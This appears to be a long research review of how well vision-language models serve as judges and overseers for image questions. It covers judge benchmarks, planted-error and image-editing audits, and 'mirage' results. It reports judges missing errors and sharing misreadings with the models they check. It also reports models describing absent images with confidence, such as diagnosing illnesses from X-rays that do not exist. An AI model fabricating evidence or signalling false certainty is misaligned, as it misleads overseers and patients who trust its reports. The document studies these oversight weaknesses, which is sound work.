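Hu and colleagues report 75–80% for Gemini 3 Pro across the tasks, against more than 90% for humans. The human figure appears to be how often annotators agreed with one another, not the score of people who took the test. On the three generation tasks, agreement was 95.6%, but only after Hu and colleagues had removed pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly, tied or had no clear preference, which left about half of the pairs.

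A different filter made those three tasks harder for models. Before any person saw a pair, nine models judged it in both orders, and Hu and colleagues discarded it if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. This removed pairs that models found easy, and a later step removed pairs that people found hard. The gap between 76% and 95% is real for the remaining pairs, but the two filters make it larger than it would be on an ordinary sample of answers.

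For questions about images, three annotators checked the reasoning in each answer separately instead of comparing answers. A preferred answer had to be correct, with reasoning that all three accepted. A rejected answer was either wrong, or right with reasoning in which all three found major errors. The annotators therefore agree on every preferred answer by construction, and the benchmark provides no independent measure of how well a person would do on this task.

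In the same task, the judges favored answers that contained images, which some models had produced by drawing on the original image or sketching while reasoning. GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time when the better answer contained an image and the worse one was only text, but 38.9% of the time when the better answer was the one without an image. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller gap of 17.9 points. A model judge might therefore give a debater credit for drawing a box meant to mark a suitcase, even if the box surrounds a lipstick.

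Imperfect judges can still be useful. When GPT-5 picked the best of eight answers by GPT-4o on EMMA, a test of reasoning about images, accuracy rose from 32% to 45%. But GPT-5 is the stronger model, so this result doesn't show that a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model. Taking a majority vote over nine verdicts from the same judge added only about one point for the GPT and Gemini models and nothing for the Qwen models.

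### Errors planted in correct answers

A benchmark of preferences shows how often a judge agrees with people, but not which mistakes it overlooks. Khan and colleagues tested this directly by planting known errors in good answers. They took 600 questions about images from seven benchmarks, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write an answer to each and reviewed the answers by hand. Gemini then rewrote each answer to include a particular kind of error:

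- **Visual details:** a dalmatian becomes a labrador, a book under a table moves on top of it, or a park gains a statue.
- **Interpretation:** the lamps at a Diwali celebration become candles, or a contemplative man becomes a bored one.
- **Reasoning:** a population rises by 12% instead of 15%.
- **Long descriptions:** a knight rides under a bright moon in a picture set in daytime.

Annotators compared every altered answer with the original. They kept errors that were subtle but deserved a lower mark, rejected absurd ones, and set aside harmless changes, such as paraphrases, as a separate control. The table shows how often judges missed the errors.

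| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Qwen3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, simple prompt | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| One answer, separate criteria | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| One answer with a reference | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |
| Two answers, simple prompt | 13.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Two answers, separate criteria | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |

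The finding in the abstract that judges sometimes missed more than half of the errors applies only to a second part of the study, on generated images. For answers about images, the highest rate of missed errors was 47.6%, from Claude Opus 4.6 with a general marking scheme.

The rows count missed errors differently. When scoring a single answer without a reference, the judge misses an error if it gives the altered answer the same mark as the original. With a reference, it misses an error if it still gives the altered answer full marks. In a comparison, it misses an error if it fails to choose the original answer alone.

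Single-answer marks also changed often after harmless changes. With separate criteria, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its marks for 75.4% of the planted errors and 73.7% of the harmless changes. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 71.8% and 71.6%. Gemini with the simple prompt separated the two somewhat better, at 67.7% and 56.6%. These rates count both lower and higher marks, so the judges may have lowered marks more consistently for real errors. Still, a changed mark is poor evidence that the judge detected the error.

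Comparing two answers looks much more reliable than judging one, but the two answers in these comparisons are nearly identical except for the error, which hints at where the error might be. If one description of a suitcase mentions four batteries and the other five, the judge knows to count the batteries. An overseer would rarely have this hint. Someone who receives a single description has to work out what to check, and two answers sampled from one model may both contain the same mistake.

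When judges compared two equally good answers, they still usually picked a winner. This does little harm in a ranking over thousands of pairs, but in training it rewards the model for a difference that doesn't matter.

The judges' justifications explain only a few of the missed errors. Judges sometimes mentioned an error but did not lower the mark, mainly when scoring single answers. Giving judges more computation for reasoning helped them score single answers about images but generally made their comparisons worse. Khan and colleagues could not say why, because the developers do not release the models' full reasoning.

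### Generous marks for answers about videos

Single-answer scoring can also be too generous. *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) had models score answers to questions about short videos on a scale of 1 to 5. Video-LLaVA gave averages close to 4 for nearly every kind of question, whichever model had answered. LLaMA-VID typically gave more than 3.7.

Liu and Zhang compared these marks with the results of a debate between text-only models, which had reference answers but no access to the videos. The debate gave LLaMA-VID's own answers averages below 2. GPT-4o, which was given the videos, scored the same answers between 1.77 and 2.48, much closer to the debate's averages.

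No humans marked the answers in this comparison. Liu and Zhang assume that the debate is the most reliable method because it has the reference answers. GPT-4o was also one of the debaters, so some of its agreement with the debate may reflect its own marking tendencies. But the difference between a 4 and a 2 is large, and a judge that gives nearly everything a 4 gives almost no information about which answers to reward.

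GPT-4o's marks did not consistently improve when it first read reviews from a mix of reliable and unreliable judges. Training Video-LLaVA to understand videos better was not enough to make it a reliable judge either.

### What removing the image shows

A judge could overlook an error because it misread the image or because it hardly used the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* tested the second possibility by removing the image and measuring accuracy again. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 65.5% on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on VL-RewardBench. Each of the six judges tested lost less than five percentage points on both benchmarks.

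The judges seemed to rely on how informative an answer was. In one example, a question asks for the name of a park. The first answer states that the image does not show the name, and the second gives a made-up name and states that it is on a bench. The judge picks the second answer, although the same model answers correctly when asked the question directly.

To measure this tendency, GPT-4o labeled the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. People had preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 59 percentage points lower on those pairs than on the rest. Together with its overall accuracy of 66.5%, this implies that it was right about 85% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer and about 26% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. On a set split evenly between the two kinds of pairs,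 it would score about 56%.

By this classification, a judge that always chose the more informative answer would score 68% on the original benchmark, slightly more than GPT-4o scored with the image. The benchmark therefore rewards a preference for informative answers that does not depend on the image. Length explains only part of this preference, because the 59-point difference fell to 44.6 points when the researchers made the answers equal in length.

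A remedy called BIRCH has the judge use the image to correct both answers, then compare the originals with the corrected version. This raised accuracy by up to 9.8 points. Like the witness in Lai and Huang's experiments, BIRCH makes the judge commit to an account of the image before evaluating the text.

The judges may still have used the image, even though they lost little accuracy without it. Suppose a judge is right on 66 of 100 pairs with the image and 65 without it. Adding the image may have changed its verdict on only one pair, or it may have corrected 20 verdicts and made 19 correct ones wrong. Accuracy differs by one point either way, so an experimenter has to compare the verdicts on each pair to distinguish the two cases.

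### Editing the image so that the truth changes

Khanbayov and Kurban do this with the altered chains of reasoning described earlier, in which a single claim about the image is false. They keep the text fixed and edit the image so that the false claim becomes true. For example, if a chart shows a bar at 40 and the false claim is that it is at 55, they redraw the bar at 55. A judge that uses the bar should reject the reasoning with the original chart and accept it with the edited one.

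A verdict might also change for no good reason, as the marks for paraphrased answers did. As a control, Khanbayov and Kurban save the original image again in a way that leaves its content intact. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is

VGS = F − H

where F is the share of verdicts that change after the truth-changing edit, and H is the share that change after the harmless re-encoding. A judge that ignores the image scores 0. A judge that always follows the truth scores 1, but so does one that always gives the opposite verdict, so the score measures use of the image and not accuracy.

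The second measure, GEDR, is the detection rate on the unedited image. Given that image, the judge scores both the correct reasoning and the version with the false visual claim. GEDR is the share of cases in which the correct version gets the higher score, so a tie counts as a failure.

A low VGS can arise because the judge ignored the image or because it failed to register the edit. Comparing VGS with GEDR helps to separate these. Let p₁ be the share of original images in which the judge reads the disputed detail correctly, and p₂ the share of edited images in which it does. The argument then has three steps:

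1. The two versions of the reasoning are equally plausible as text, so the judge can prefer the correct one only by reading the detail in the original image. Therefore GEDR = p₁.
2. With the original image, the judge rejects the false claim. Its verdict changes after the edit only if it reads the new detail. Therefore F = p₂, and VGS = p₂ − H.
3. Subtracting gives GEDR − VGS = p₁ − p₂ + H, which rearranges to

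missed edits = p₁ − p₂ = (GEDR − VGS) − H

Suppose a judge examines 100 suitcase X-rays, each showing four batteries, and then versions edited to add a fifth. It counts correctly in 80 originals and 55 edited images, and changes five verdicts when the originals are re-saved without edits. GEDR is 0.80 and VGS is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50. The missed edits come to (0.80 − 0.50) − 0.05 = 0.25, or 25 of the 100 images, the difference between 80 and 55. This figure is net, because any edited images the judge read correctly after misreading the originals would offset some of the misses.

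Gemini-3.5-Flash had the highest scores of the nine judges that Khanbayov and Kurban audited in August 2026. Its GEDR was 0.87 and its VGS was 0.70, a difference of 0.17. Missed edits account for 0.14 of that difference, according to the published figure, so harmless re-encoding must have changed about 3% of its verdicts. Under the assumptions above, it read the disputed detail in about 87% of original images and 73% of edited ones.

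| Judge | VGS | GEDR | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

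VisualPRM-8B did better than several larger general models, probably because it was trained specifically to check steps of reasoning about images.

The audit also shows why removing the image is a crude test: a judge may react to a missing picture without paying much attention to what a picture contains. The four commercial judges changed 77% of their verdicts when given a blank image and 57% when given the wrong image. Four open models changed more verdicts with the wrong image (41%) than with a blank one (24%).

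### The false alarm on ScienceQA

On ScienceQA, where the questions use maps of US states, Llama-3.2-Vision preferred the correct reasoning every time when judging with the original maps (a GEDR of 1.00), yet its VGS was 0.00. Taken alone, the VGS would suggest that the judge ignores the map.

The judge could hardly have gotten all 22 cases right from the text alone. Even at 0.64, the highest rate any judge reached in the text-only tests described earlier, the chance of doing so is about 1 in 18,000. The judge must have used the maps, so the zero is a false alarm.

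The formula gives missed edits of (1.00 − 0.00) − 0.00 = 1.00, which would mean the judge could read every original map and no edited one. More likely, the judge's scores changed after the edits without crossing the line between rejecting and accepting, which Khanbayov and Kurban report could happen on ScienceQA. VGS counts only changes that cross that line, while GEDR counts any difference between two scores.

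Llama-3.2-Vision used the image on these maps, but its average GEDR of 0.48 implies a rate of only about 0.31 on the other three datasets. It also judged poorly in a separate test on charts, where it chose an answer that contradicted the image 71% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 11% of the time, the best result of the eight judges, although its VGS and GEDR were among the lowest. Neither VGS nor GEDR predicted which judges would do well on the chart test.

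Of the 36 results (nine judges on four datasets), six combined a VGS below 0.20 with a GEDR above one half, the limit for a judge without the image. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend reporting the two metrics together, which takes no extra work because the audit already collects both.

### How far the audit can be trusted

The formula assumes that a verdict depends on one visual detail and that the correct and false versions are equally plausible as text. It also assumes that a judge that misreads the original image never reads the exact false value. This last assumption is reasonable for the height of a bar, but it must fail when only two values are possible, as in two of the four datasets, HallusionBench and MathVista. The figures for missed edits are therefore less trustworthy for those two. On MathVista, some judges also gave "yes" answers much higher scores than equally correct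 "no" answers.

The samples are small, with 100 charts, 104 cases from HallusionBench, 22 maps and 16 cases from MathVista. The averages in the table give each dataset equal weight, so the 16 MathVista cases count as much as the 104 from HallusionBench. Eight of the nine judges were a generation old by the time of the audit. Nobody repeated any test to see whether the same judge would give the same verdicts.

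Judges might also have reacted to traces of the editing rather than to the new content. Khanbayov and Kurban checked this by applying the same editing tool to an irrelevant part of the image. Using this control changed VGS by only 0.025 on average for eight judges. The main text also gives a control result for Gemini-3.5-Flash, but an appendix says they collected no control data for that model, so it is unclear whether its score was checked.

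Their explanation for the missed edits also needs more support. If judges miss edits because the changes are hard to perceive, they should miss small changes more often than large ones. On charts, where the size of a change is easy to vary, three of four judges showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed only a slight one. The formula can still measure the shortfall in the verdicts, but the judges may miss edits because of how they weigh the image against the text.

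Khanbayov and Kurban noticed that GEDR was usually higher than VGS before they worked out why. They then wrote down the prediction and tested it on a new judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and it held on all four datasets. On the charts, however, this judge's GEDR was only 0.21, too low to establish that it used the image at all.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A judge that always uses the image can still approve a wrong answer if it misreads the image in the same way as the model that answered. Tests with planted errors are poorly suited to finding these shared misreadings because they add a chosen mistake to a correct answer, whereas a model's own mistakes occur where the image is hard to read.

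Suppose a model counts the batteries in 1,000 X-rays and gets 200 wrong. A judge makes its own count and approves any answer that matches. It counts correctly wherever the model did, but makes the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 200 that the model got wrong. If an experimenter plants errors in the model's 800 correct answers, the judge catches all of them. It catches 80 of the model's own 200 mistakes, or 40%.

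A developer who sees the judge approve 920 of 1,000 answers may believe that the model is 92% accurate, when its true accuracy is 80%. Training on these verdicts could correct the 80 wrong answers that the judge rejects. The judge would then approve every answer, but the model would be only 88% accurate. The same problem arises when a model labels its own answers for training, as OmniLMM did.

Real models share many mistakes. By the earlier estimate, LLaVA-OneVision also made nearly half of the errors that Qwen2.5-VL made on MME. VL-RewardBench suggests that a larger judge can still make the same mistakes as smaller models. Its hallucination pairs came from cases that four small models had all misjudged, and Qwen2-VL-72B judged only 32.8% of them correctly, well below chance. Qwen2-VL-72B belongs to the same family as one of the four, but Phi-3.5-Vision, from a different developer, scored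 even lower, at 22.4%.

These low scores could reflect a shared preference for the more informative answer, which was also strong on this benchmark, rather than shared errors in reading the images. The two causes would need different remedies, because a better description of the image could help a judge that makes too little use of the image but not one that misreads it.

The way other tests were built may also hide shared errors. The first filter in Multimodal RewardBench 2 removed pairs on which nearly all nine model verdicts agreed, without checking whether the verdicts were right. If the models all preferred the same wrong image, the pair was removed before any annotator saw it. In the planted-error test, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both the original answers and the errors, and was also one of the judges. People reviewed its answers, so the test favours images that Gemini had read correctly.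 This may partly explain why Gemini had the lowest miss rates in comparisons.

Choosing a judge from another developer may reduce the overlap, but the result for Phi-3.5-Vision shows that it does not always do so. A vote among several judges corrects a mistake only if most of them do not make it. A developer could measure the overlap by having the model and the judge each count the batteries in the specially packed suitcases proposed earlier, and checking how often they give the same wrong number.

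## Where models exceed people on image questions and where they do not, 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 do better than individual experts on some questions about images and far worse than ordinary adults on others. Scalable oversight matters most for the first kind, where a person can no longer reliably check the model's answer by looking at the image. On the second kind, people can still catch mistakes that several models share.

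### Everyday inference and basic perception

People do much better than models on questions about what a scene implies. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 522 such questions about photographs and video clips. One asks whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another asks why someone stopped running after a bus. Twenty annotators answered in their own words and were right 93.1% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, was right 53.6% of the time.

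The gap was widest on social questions, where GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1% and people 89.1%. The model also had trouble with simple geometry. One question was whether the T in a "WAL-MART" sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra answered yes and gave as its reason that the two were vertically aligned, but the T was not above the stop sign.

Guo and colleagues used another model to sort 8,573 wrong answers by cause. It attributed 53% to misreading something visible, 41% to missing something implied and 5% to faulty reasoning. These shares are approximate because the model classified each error from the question, the reference answer and the wrong answer.

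Letting models use software tools on the image narrowed the gap. On 388 of the questions, tools raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3%. Closer inspection helped models find cues they had missed, but it did not help them judge depth. Four set-ups together mistook objects that overlap in the picture for objects lined up in space 102 times without tools and 101 times with them.

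Models have improved much faster on visual puzzles. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 puzzles like those in children's books, such as following a tangled line or counting stacked blocks. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while 16 adults with university degrees scored 94.1%. Later that year, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page listed 85.7% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and 90.5% for the best model it was compared with. Both scores are for models that could run Python code.

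Success on these puzzles does not seem to carry over to everyday scenes, since Kimi K3 scored only 25.5% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, where it had no tools. The rise on BabyVision may come partly from the code and partly from training on similar puzzles. Chen and colleagues used the same procedure to collect 1,400 more puzzles for training.

Models are still weak at counting. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions that people had found easy, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 65.6%, although a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. It solved 83.4% of the questions about fine visual differences but only 27.5% of the counting questions, and no other model did better at counting. A passenger might therefore still be able to help check how many batteries are in a suitcase, at least if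 the batteries are recognisable.

### Generated images and chest X-rays

A model's lead over people is clearest on questions about AI-generated images. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models and five human experts on what an image shows, its visual quality, whether it is a real photograph, and whether it is harmful or unfair. Gemini 3 Pro scored about eight points higher than the best expert overall. Most models scored much lower, at around 60%.

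The detailed results on what an image shows suggest that much of the lead comes from knowledge.

| Questions about what an image shows | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Best expert (%) | Lowest-scoring expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.0 | 80.6 | 79.6 |
| Outside knowledge of terms | 90.1 | 62.2 | 61.0 |
| Numbers | 92.0 | 88.5 | 88.5 |

The published percentages are consistent with a test of 412 questions, 82 of them about terms. Without those 82, the best expert would score about 85% and Gemini 3 Pro about 91%, cutting Gemini's lead from ten points to six. The experts could look things up when a question needed world knowledge. On the 26 questions about numbers, both experts in the table beat GPT-5.2 (76.9%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (73.1%).

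A model can outscore radiologists on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on multiple-choice questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark with about 696,000 questions, leaving out the images. On questions it had not trained on, the model outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average and also beat the leading vision-language models.

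The model could not have learned to read an X-ray this way, so it must have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and possible answers, which the radiologists had no reason to study. Its explanations were still comparable to those of models given the image, and sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

### Charts and expert questions

Current leaderboards for charts and expert questions mostly compare models with each other. Chartography, which appears on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, tests specialised graphics such as survival curves and contour maps. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra 71%.

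Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 tasks involving scientific images and gives them tools for running code and inspecting images. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 64% of the tasks correctly in all three attempts, and GPT-6 Astra answered 63%. Without scores for scientists on the same tasks, these results do not show whether the models outperform them.

Hugging Face lists a top score of 83.0% without tools and 86.5% with them on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the college-level test MMMU. Paired scores on this benchmark are for models without and with tools, in that order, according to NVIDIA's documentation for Kimi K3.

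The table gives the best available score for each kind of question. Conditions differ between rows, so scores in the same column are not comparable.

| Kind of question | Best model (%) | People (%) | Who the people were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (BabyVision) | 90.5, with code | 94.1 | 16 adults with degrees |
| Easy perception (HumanSightBench) | 65.6, any of three attempts | 100, by selection | Three annotators per question |
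| Physical inference (Humanity's Sixth Sense) | 53.6 | 94.9 | 20 annotators |
| Social inference (Humanity's Sixth Sense) | 46.1 | 89.1 | The same 20 annotators |
| Professional charts (Chartography) | 71.6 | None listed | – |
| Scientific images (VIALS-AA) | 64, all of three attempts | None listed | – |
| College-level questions (MMMU-Pro) | 86.5, with tools | None listed | – |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | Over 10% above people, without images | Average not stated | Radiologists |
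| Content of generated images | 91.0 | 80.6 | Best of five experts |

### How much of a score comes from the image

The X-ray result is an extreme case of a common problem. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from questions in six benchmarks and gave the questions to four vision-language models without telling them that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The models often described an image that was not there and reasoned from the description, which the researchers call a mirage.

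A model can outscore people on image questions without making better use of the image. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with the image and 60% without it, while a person answers 75% with the image and 30% without it. The image adds 20 points to the model's score and 45 to the person's. Agrawal and colleagues' 2015 results also imply a larger gain for people, with the image adding about 42 points to people's accuracy and about seven to that of the best system in the study.

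Subtracting the two scores can underestimate how often the model reads the image, because it may also read it on questions it would have guessed correctly. Let a be its accuracy with the image, g its accuracy without the image, and s the share of questions on which it reads the image well enough to answer. Suppose it falls back on its guess for the rest, and that images are equally easy to read whether or not the answer is guessable. Then

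a = s + (1 − s) × g

which rearranges to

s = (a − g) / (1 − g)

The share s is 0.20 / 0.40 = 50% for the model and 0.45 / 0.70, or about 64%, for the person. If readable images are unusually common or rare among the guessable questions, the model's true share could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

Asadi and colleagues get closer to the true share by removing every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image. This left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images. The table gives their accuracy figures and percentages calculated from their counts.

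| Benchmark and model | With image (%) | Without image (%) | Added by image (points) | With image, remaining questions only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28.1 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 18.4 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 72.8 |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 17.7 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
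| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 36.7 | 23.2 |

On MMMU-Pro, the models still answered about 70% of the remaining questions correctly, so they must have been using the images. On MicroVQA, they answered fewer than a quarter correctly. Benchmarks on which the same models get broadly similar scores can therefore depend on the images to very different degrees. The ranking of models can also change. GPT-5.1 was eight points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full MMMU-Pro but about one point behind on the remaining questions.

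The headline figure is 70–80%, but the models in the six rows above kept between 47% and 73% of their accuracy without the image. Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without the image exceeded the amount the image added. But by their own counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without the image, and the image added 36.7 points.

The headline figure also includes lucky guesses. Picking at random among the four options in MMMU-Pro gives 25%, about a third of GPT-5.1's score of 76.0%. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, has yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scores 80% on such questions with the scans would score 50% by guessing at random, which is 62.5% of its accuracy with them.

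The models did much better than random guessing on MMMU-Pro without images. Familiar reasons include answers that follow from general knowledge and wrong options that are easy to rule out. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the models have also learned the patterns of particular benchmarks, because just mentioning a benchmark's name raised their accuracy.

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess. Benchmark designers often use this kind of prompt to find questions that can be answered without the image, so they may miss some.

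Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored only 6.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense and answered just four of the 522 questions correctly in all three attempts. It had been told to say so if it lacked the information to answer, and might have scored higher without that instruction. Even so, the benchmark is much harder to answer from text alone than MMMU-Pro, partly because it offers no options to choose from.

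### Confidence without sight

A supervisor needs to know when a model is guessing, but models often don't show it. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images and gave them to models without any images. One was about the type of fracture visible in "this chest X-ray". Every model they tested described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When they added instructions like those common in benchmark tests, the rate for most models rose to 90–100%.

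Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from medical images that did not exist, repeating each request 200 times. The model reported illnesses more often than normal findings, and its common diagnoses included melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, the model may diagnose cancer instead of asking for the photograph.

Models sometimes guess even when told not to. In the blind test on Humanity's Sixth Sense, one question asked what had probably created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence supported this. GPT-6 Astra answered that it was a flood or mudflow, citing exposed roots and uprooted trees it had never seen, and the answer passed.

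Some benchmark scores do not show whether a model is less confident in the answers it gets wrong. On WorldVQA, another image benchmark, Hugging Face lists 51.0% for Kimi K3 and 56.7% for the highest-scoring model, in a setting called "ForceAnswer". If the setting requires an answer to every question, as its name suggests, a model that is less confident in its wrong answers will score the same as an equally accurate model that is equally confident in all its answers. The first model would be far easier to supervise, because a person could concentrate on its low-confidence answers.

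People sometimes misjudge their own accuracy too. The annotators for Humanity's Sixth Sense marked 63 of their 522 answers as unsure. They were right on 85.7% of those and 94.1% of the others, so their doubts were only a weak guide to their mistakes.

A mirage is harder to detect when the model receives the image, because its answer may have come from the image or from the text. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels each answer as mirage-like or not by comparing it with the answer the model gives without the image. It then tests whether the model's internal representations reveal the label. The label is only a proxy, since a model that reads an image correctly may give the same answer it would have guessed without it.

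### What a human score measures

The two filters that widened the gap in Multimodal RewardBench 2 can produce a human lead even when people and the model are equally accurate. Suppose a model and a group of people each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A researcher first keeps the 900 questions that the people got right. The model is right on 810 of these and wrong on 90. The researcher then discards 700 of the 810 because they are too easy for models. People got all 200 remaining questions right, while the model got 110 right, or 55%.

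To build HumanSightBench, Su and colleagues kept only questions that three annotators all answered correctly, then removed those that models had mastered. The benchmark is good evidence that models often fail thousands of questions that people find easy. Because of this selection, it cannot show how far ahead people are on ordinary questions about images.

Humanity's Sixth Sense used a milder selection. Its annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and 522 survived three rounds of review. Reviewers rejected questions that were ambiguous or needed only a closer look, rather than those that models found easy. But agreement on each answer also had to be unanimous, which would tend to raise the human score. The human lead of nearly 40 points is probably too large for this to explain fully.

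Some answers also remain matters of opinion. One question asks who in a meeting is paying the least attention. GPT-6 Astra chose a man looking at the camera, but the reference answer is a woman looking down, who might be taking notes. Guo and colleagues accept that results on questions about people's thoughts and feelings measure agreement with annotators rather than the truth. Differences of opinion cannot explain the model's failures on physical questions, such as the one about the falling letter.

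The comparison on generated images has the opposite bias. A team of 15 trained annotators prepared the answers, and at least three others checked each written question. The five experts then each answered alone. As in the 2021 claim of human parity, a model can score higher than an individual by matching the panel's usual answer. A group of experts who discussed each image might have scored higher than any one of them.

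Scores also depend on how a benchmark counts repeated attempts. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly each time, and its attempts are independent, it will be right at least once in three attempts 94% of the time, but all three times only 22% of the time. HumanSightBench uses the first standard, VIALS-AA uses the second, and Humanity's Sixth Sense averages over attempts.

Real attempts are less independent than this, but the choice of measure still affects comparisons. On VIALS-AA, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 45% of the tasks all three times, and GPT-6 Astra solved 63%. A supervisor who asks a question once would not benefit from a right answer that appears only on the third attempt.

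People and models also had different resources. On BabyVision, the highest model scores come from models that could run code, which lets them enlarge details or measure distances. A fair comparison would give people a ruler and a way to zoom in. Children took a 20-question version of BabyVision with a 45-minute limit, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The adults who scored 94.1% answered the full set of 388 questions, so the children's and adults' scores measure slightly different things.

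The right human comparison depends on who will supervise the model. Twenty paid annotators are a reasonable standard for an assistant that answers questions about street scenes, but their scores would be of little use in deciding who should check a diagnosis. To decide that, a hospital would need to know how well its own doctors read the same scans with the time and patient records they usually have.

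### Answering a question and checking an answer

All the human scores in these comparisons measure how well people answer questions, but oversight requires people to check a model's answers. The simplest check is for a person to answer the question independently and compare the two answers. How well this works depends on whether the person or the model is more accurate.

The table is for a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions and assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. It uses the accuracy of people and GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Sixth Sense, and of the best expert and Gemini 3 Pro on the questions about terms.

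| Questions | Person right, model wrong | Model right, person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday inference | 432 | 37 |
| Knowledge of terms | 62 | 341 |

On everyday inference questions, a person who rejects every answer that differs from their own will catch 432 mistakes and reject 37 correct answers. On questions about terms, an expert who does the same will reject more than five correct answers for every mistake caught, so training on those rejections would make the model worse.

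This kind of check may also catch mistakes in everyday inference that a second model would miss. When five or more models failed a question in Humanity's Sixth Sense, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer.

A person may do better at checking than at answering if the model shows its evidence. One task in VIALS-AA asks for the molecular weight of a protein that appears as a faint spot, number 22, in a laboratory image. Most people could not answer it unaided. Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times, drew guides on it and gave a range of 50–70 kilodaltons, but the correct range was 40–50. In its final marked image, it had circled the printed number 22 and the tip of the arrow beside it, and it seems to have measured from those instead of the spot.

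Someone with no training in biology could notice that mistake if they could see the spot and knew the model had to measure it. Anyone who saw only the answer and a list of 20 inspections would have more reason to trust the answer than to doubt it. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly.
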